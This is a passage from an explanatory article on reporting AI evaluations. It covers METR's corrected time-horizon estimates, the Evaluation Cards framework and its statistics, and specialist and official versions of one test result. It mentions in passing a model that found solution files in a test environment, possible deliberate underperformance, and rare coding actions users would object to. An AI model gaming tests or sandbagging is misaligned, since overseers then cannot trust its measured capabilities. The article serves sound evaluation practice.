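Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's software was supposed to choose the h and β that best fitted the results. But it also penalized large values of β, a technique called regularization, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of the data are on tasks shorter than its horizon. If the curve through those successes is too flat, it falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the horizon comes out too high. For a weak model, most of the data are failures on tasks longer than its horizon, and the same error makes the horizon too low.

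METR made the penalty so small that it had no practical effect. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The 80% horizons, which had generally been too low, went up.

The update log on METR's page of estimates has one line about this, which mentions the correction of a regularization mistake that affected its measurements but not the size or direction of the change. On March 20, METR published a much fuller account with the formulas and a chart of the old and new values for every model. METR also tried other reasonable choices in that post. Different curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to about 7 hours. Most of these results stayed inside the original intervals, but only because those were so wide. METR deserves credit for looking for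 further problems after finding one, though the log entry should have included at least the size of the change and a link.

Since the correction affected each model differently, no single factor converts old figures to new ones. Suppose an older model had a horizon of 5 hours and a newer one had 10, and the correction lowers these to 4.75 and 8. The newer model's horizon is then 1.7 times the older one's. Combining the corrected figure for the older model with the uncorrected figure for the newer one gives 2.1 times, and the opposite mistake gives 1.6. As with corrected benchmarks, the evaluator has to recalculate every figure in a comparison.

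If the developer has to correct its report, the revision note should include the date, the fault, the old and new values side by side, and whether any decision changes. A correction from 46% to 48% may matter less to most readers than the fact that the model still needs safeguards.

### Evaluation Cards

A standard format would make it easier to spot what a report leaves out. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose one, based on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Their software fills in the cards from public databases and leaderboards. Each card has information on four points:

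- Reproducibility: whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, such as the temperature and maximum answer length.
- Completeness: how many of 28 fields describing the benchmark and its results have an entry.
- Provenance: whether the score came from the model's developer or from someone else.
- Comparability: whether scores from different set-ups or organisations differ by more than 5%.

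The team applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one of the basic settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers had supplied none. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

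The rate of disagreement between organisations depends heavily on which comparisons one counts. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 of 181 groups of scores, or about half, differed by more than 5%, but the paper also gives a figure of 7.2% for a broader set of pairs with scores from several parties.

The median benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the fields, but this figure probably understates how well benchmarks are documented. Much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark may therefore score low because it lacks such a description, even if it is well documented elsewhere. Some of the missing settings may also be in papers or system cards outside the databases.

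The 5% threshold ignores chance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. With the variances in the developer's example, two runs of the same 100 tasks would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five. With 2,000 such tasks, a gap of 3 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the card wouldn't flag it. Dividing the gap by the combined uncertainty, as the developer did with the outside team's score, would be better.

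The cards also leave process decisions, such as pilot runs and mid-test changes, to other records like preregistrations. None of the results in the collection linked to a preregistration. A developer could therefore fill in a card completely without revealing that it had run the test ten times and kept the best result.

The most useful idea for the developer is that each card has two views of the same record. One view shows researchers which settings are missing or differ between scores. The default view, for officials and other readers, replaces these details with plain statements, such as that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. It also has short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. People the team interviewed liked the cards, but the team has not yet systematically tested how well readers understand them.

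### One result for two readers

The developer can likewise write its report twice. For a specialist, it might read:

> The model succeeded in 46% of 500 trials, made up of five runs of 100 tasks (46%, 44%, 49%, 45% and 46%). The 95% interval is 43% to 49% for these tasks and 38% to 54% for tasks of this kind. The 50% limit applies to tasks of this kind, so the test does not rule out that the model has reached it. Assuming all true rates were equally likely before the test, the probability that it has is about 17%. The developer corrected the grader after the first run and re-graded the stored outputs. Seven trials crashed, so the developer fixed the cause and repeated them. Counting all seven as failures would give 45%. There were no other runs. The appendix lists the model version, harness, prompts, token limit and grader. The intervals do not cover changes to the prompts or harness, weak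 elicitation or deliberate underperformance. An outside team got 55%, but the model had found solution files in that team's environment. No outside team has yet confirmed the 46%. The developer will add 308 tasks and run all 408 five times. If the average stays at 46%, the upper end of the interval for tasks of this kind will be just below 50%.

For an official, it might read:

> The test did not settle whether the model has reached a 50% success rate, the level at which it needs stronger safeguards. The model succeeded in 46% of attempts, but with only 100 tasks, its true rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 54%. The developer estimates about a one-in-six chance that the model has reached 50%, and the chance is higher if the test did not bring out everything the model can do. The developer has therefore added the safeguards. It will run a larger test within three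 months and remove them only if that test puts the model below 50%. The developer ran this test itself, and no outside team has confirmed the result.

The official's version leaves out the interval from 43% to 49%. The interval is correct, but because it is entirely below 50%, a hurried reader could take it as a pass. The official's version also gives the probability as one chance in six instead of 17%, because a count is often easier to picture. Transformer similarly restated a rate of 0.00251 from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, explaining that in about one coding task in 400, the model had done something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

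The two versions also begin differently, so a journalist who copies only the first sentence will report either that the model scored 46% (from the specialist's version) or that the test didn't settle the question (from the official's).
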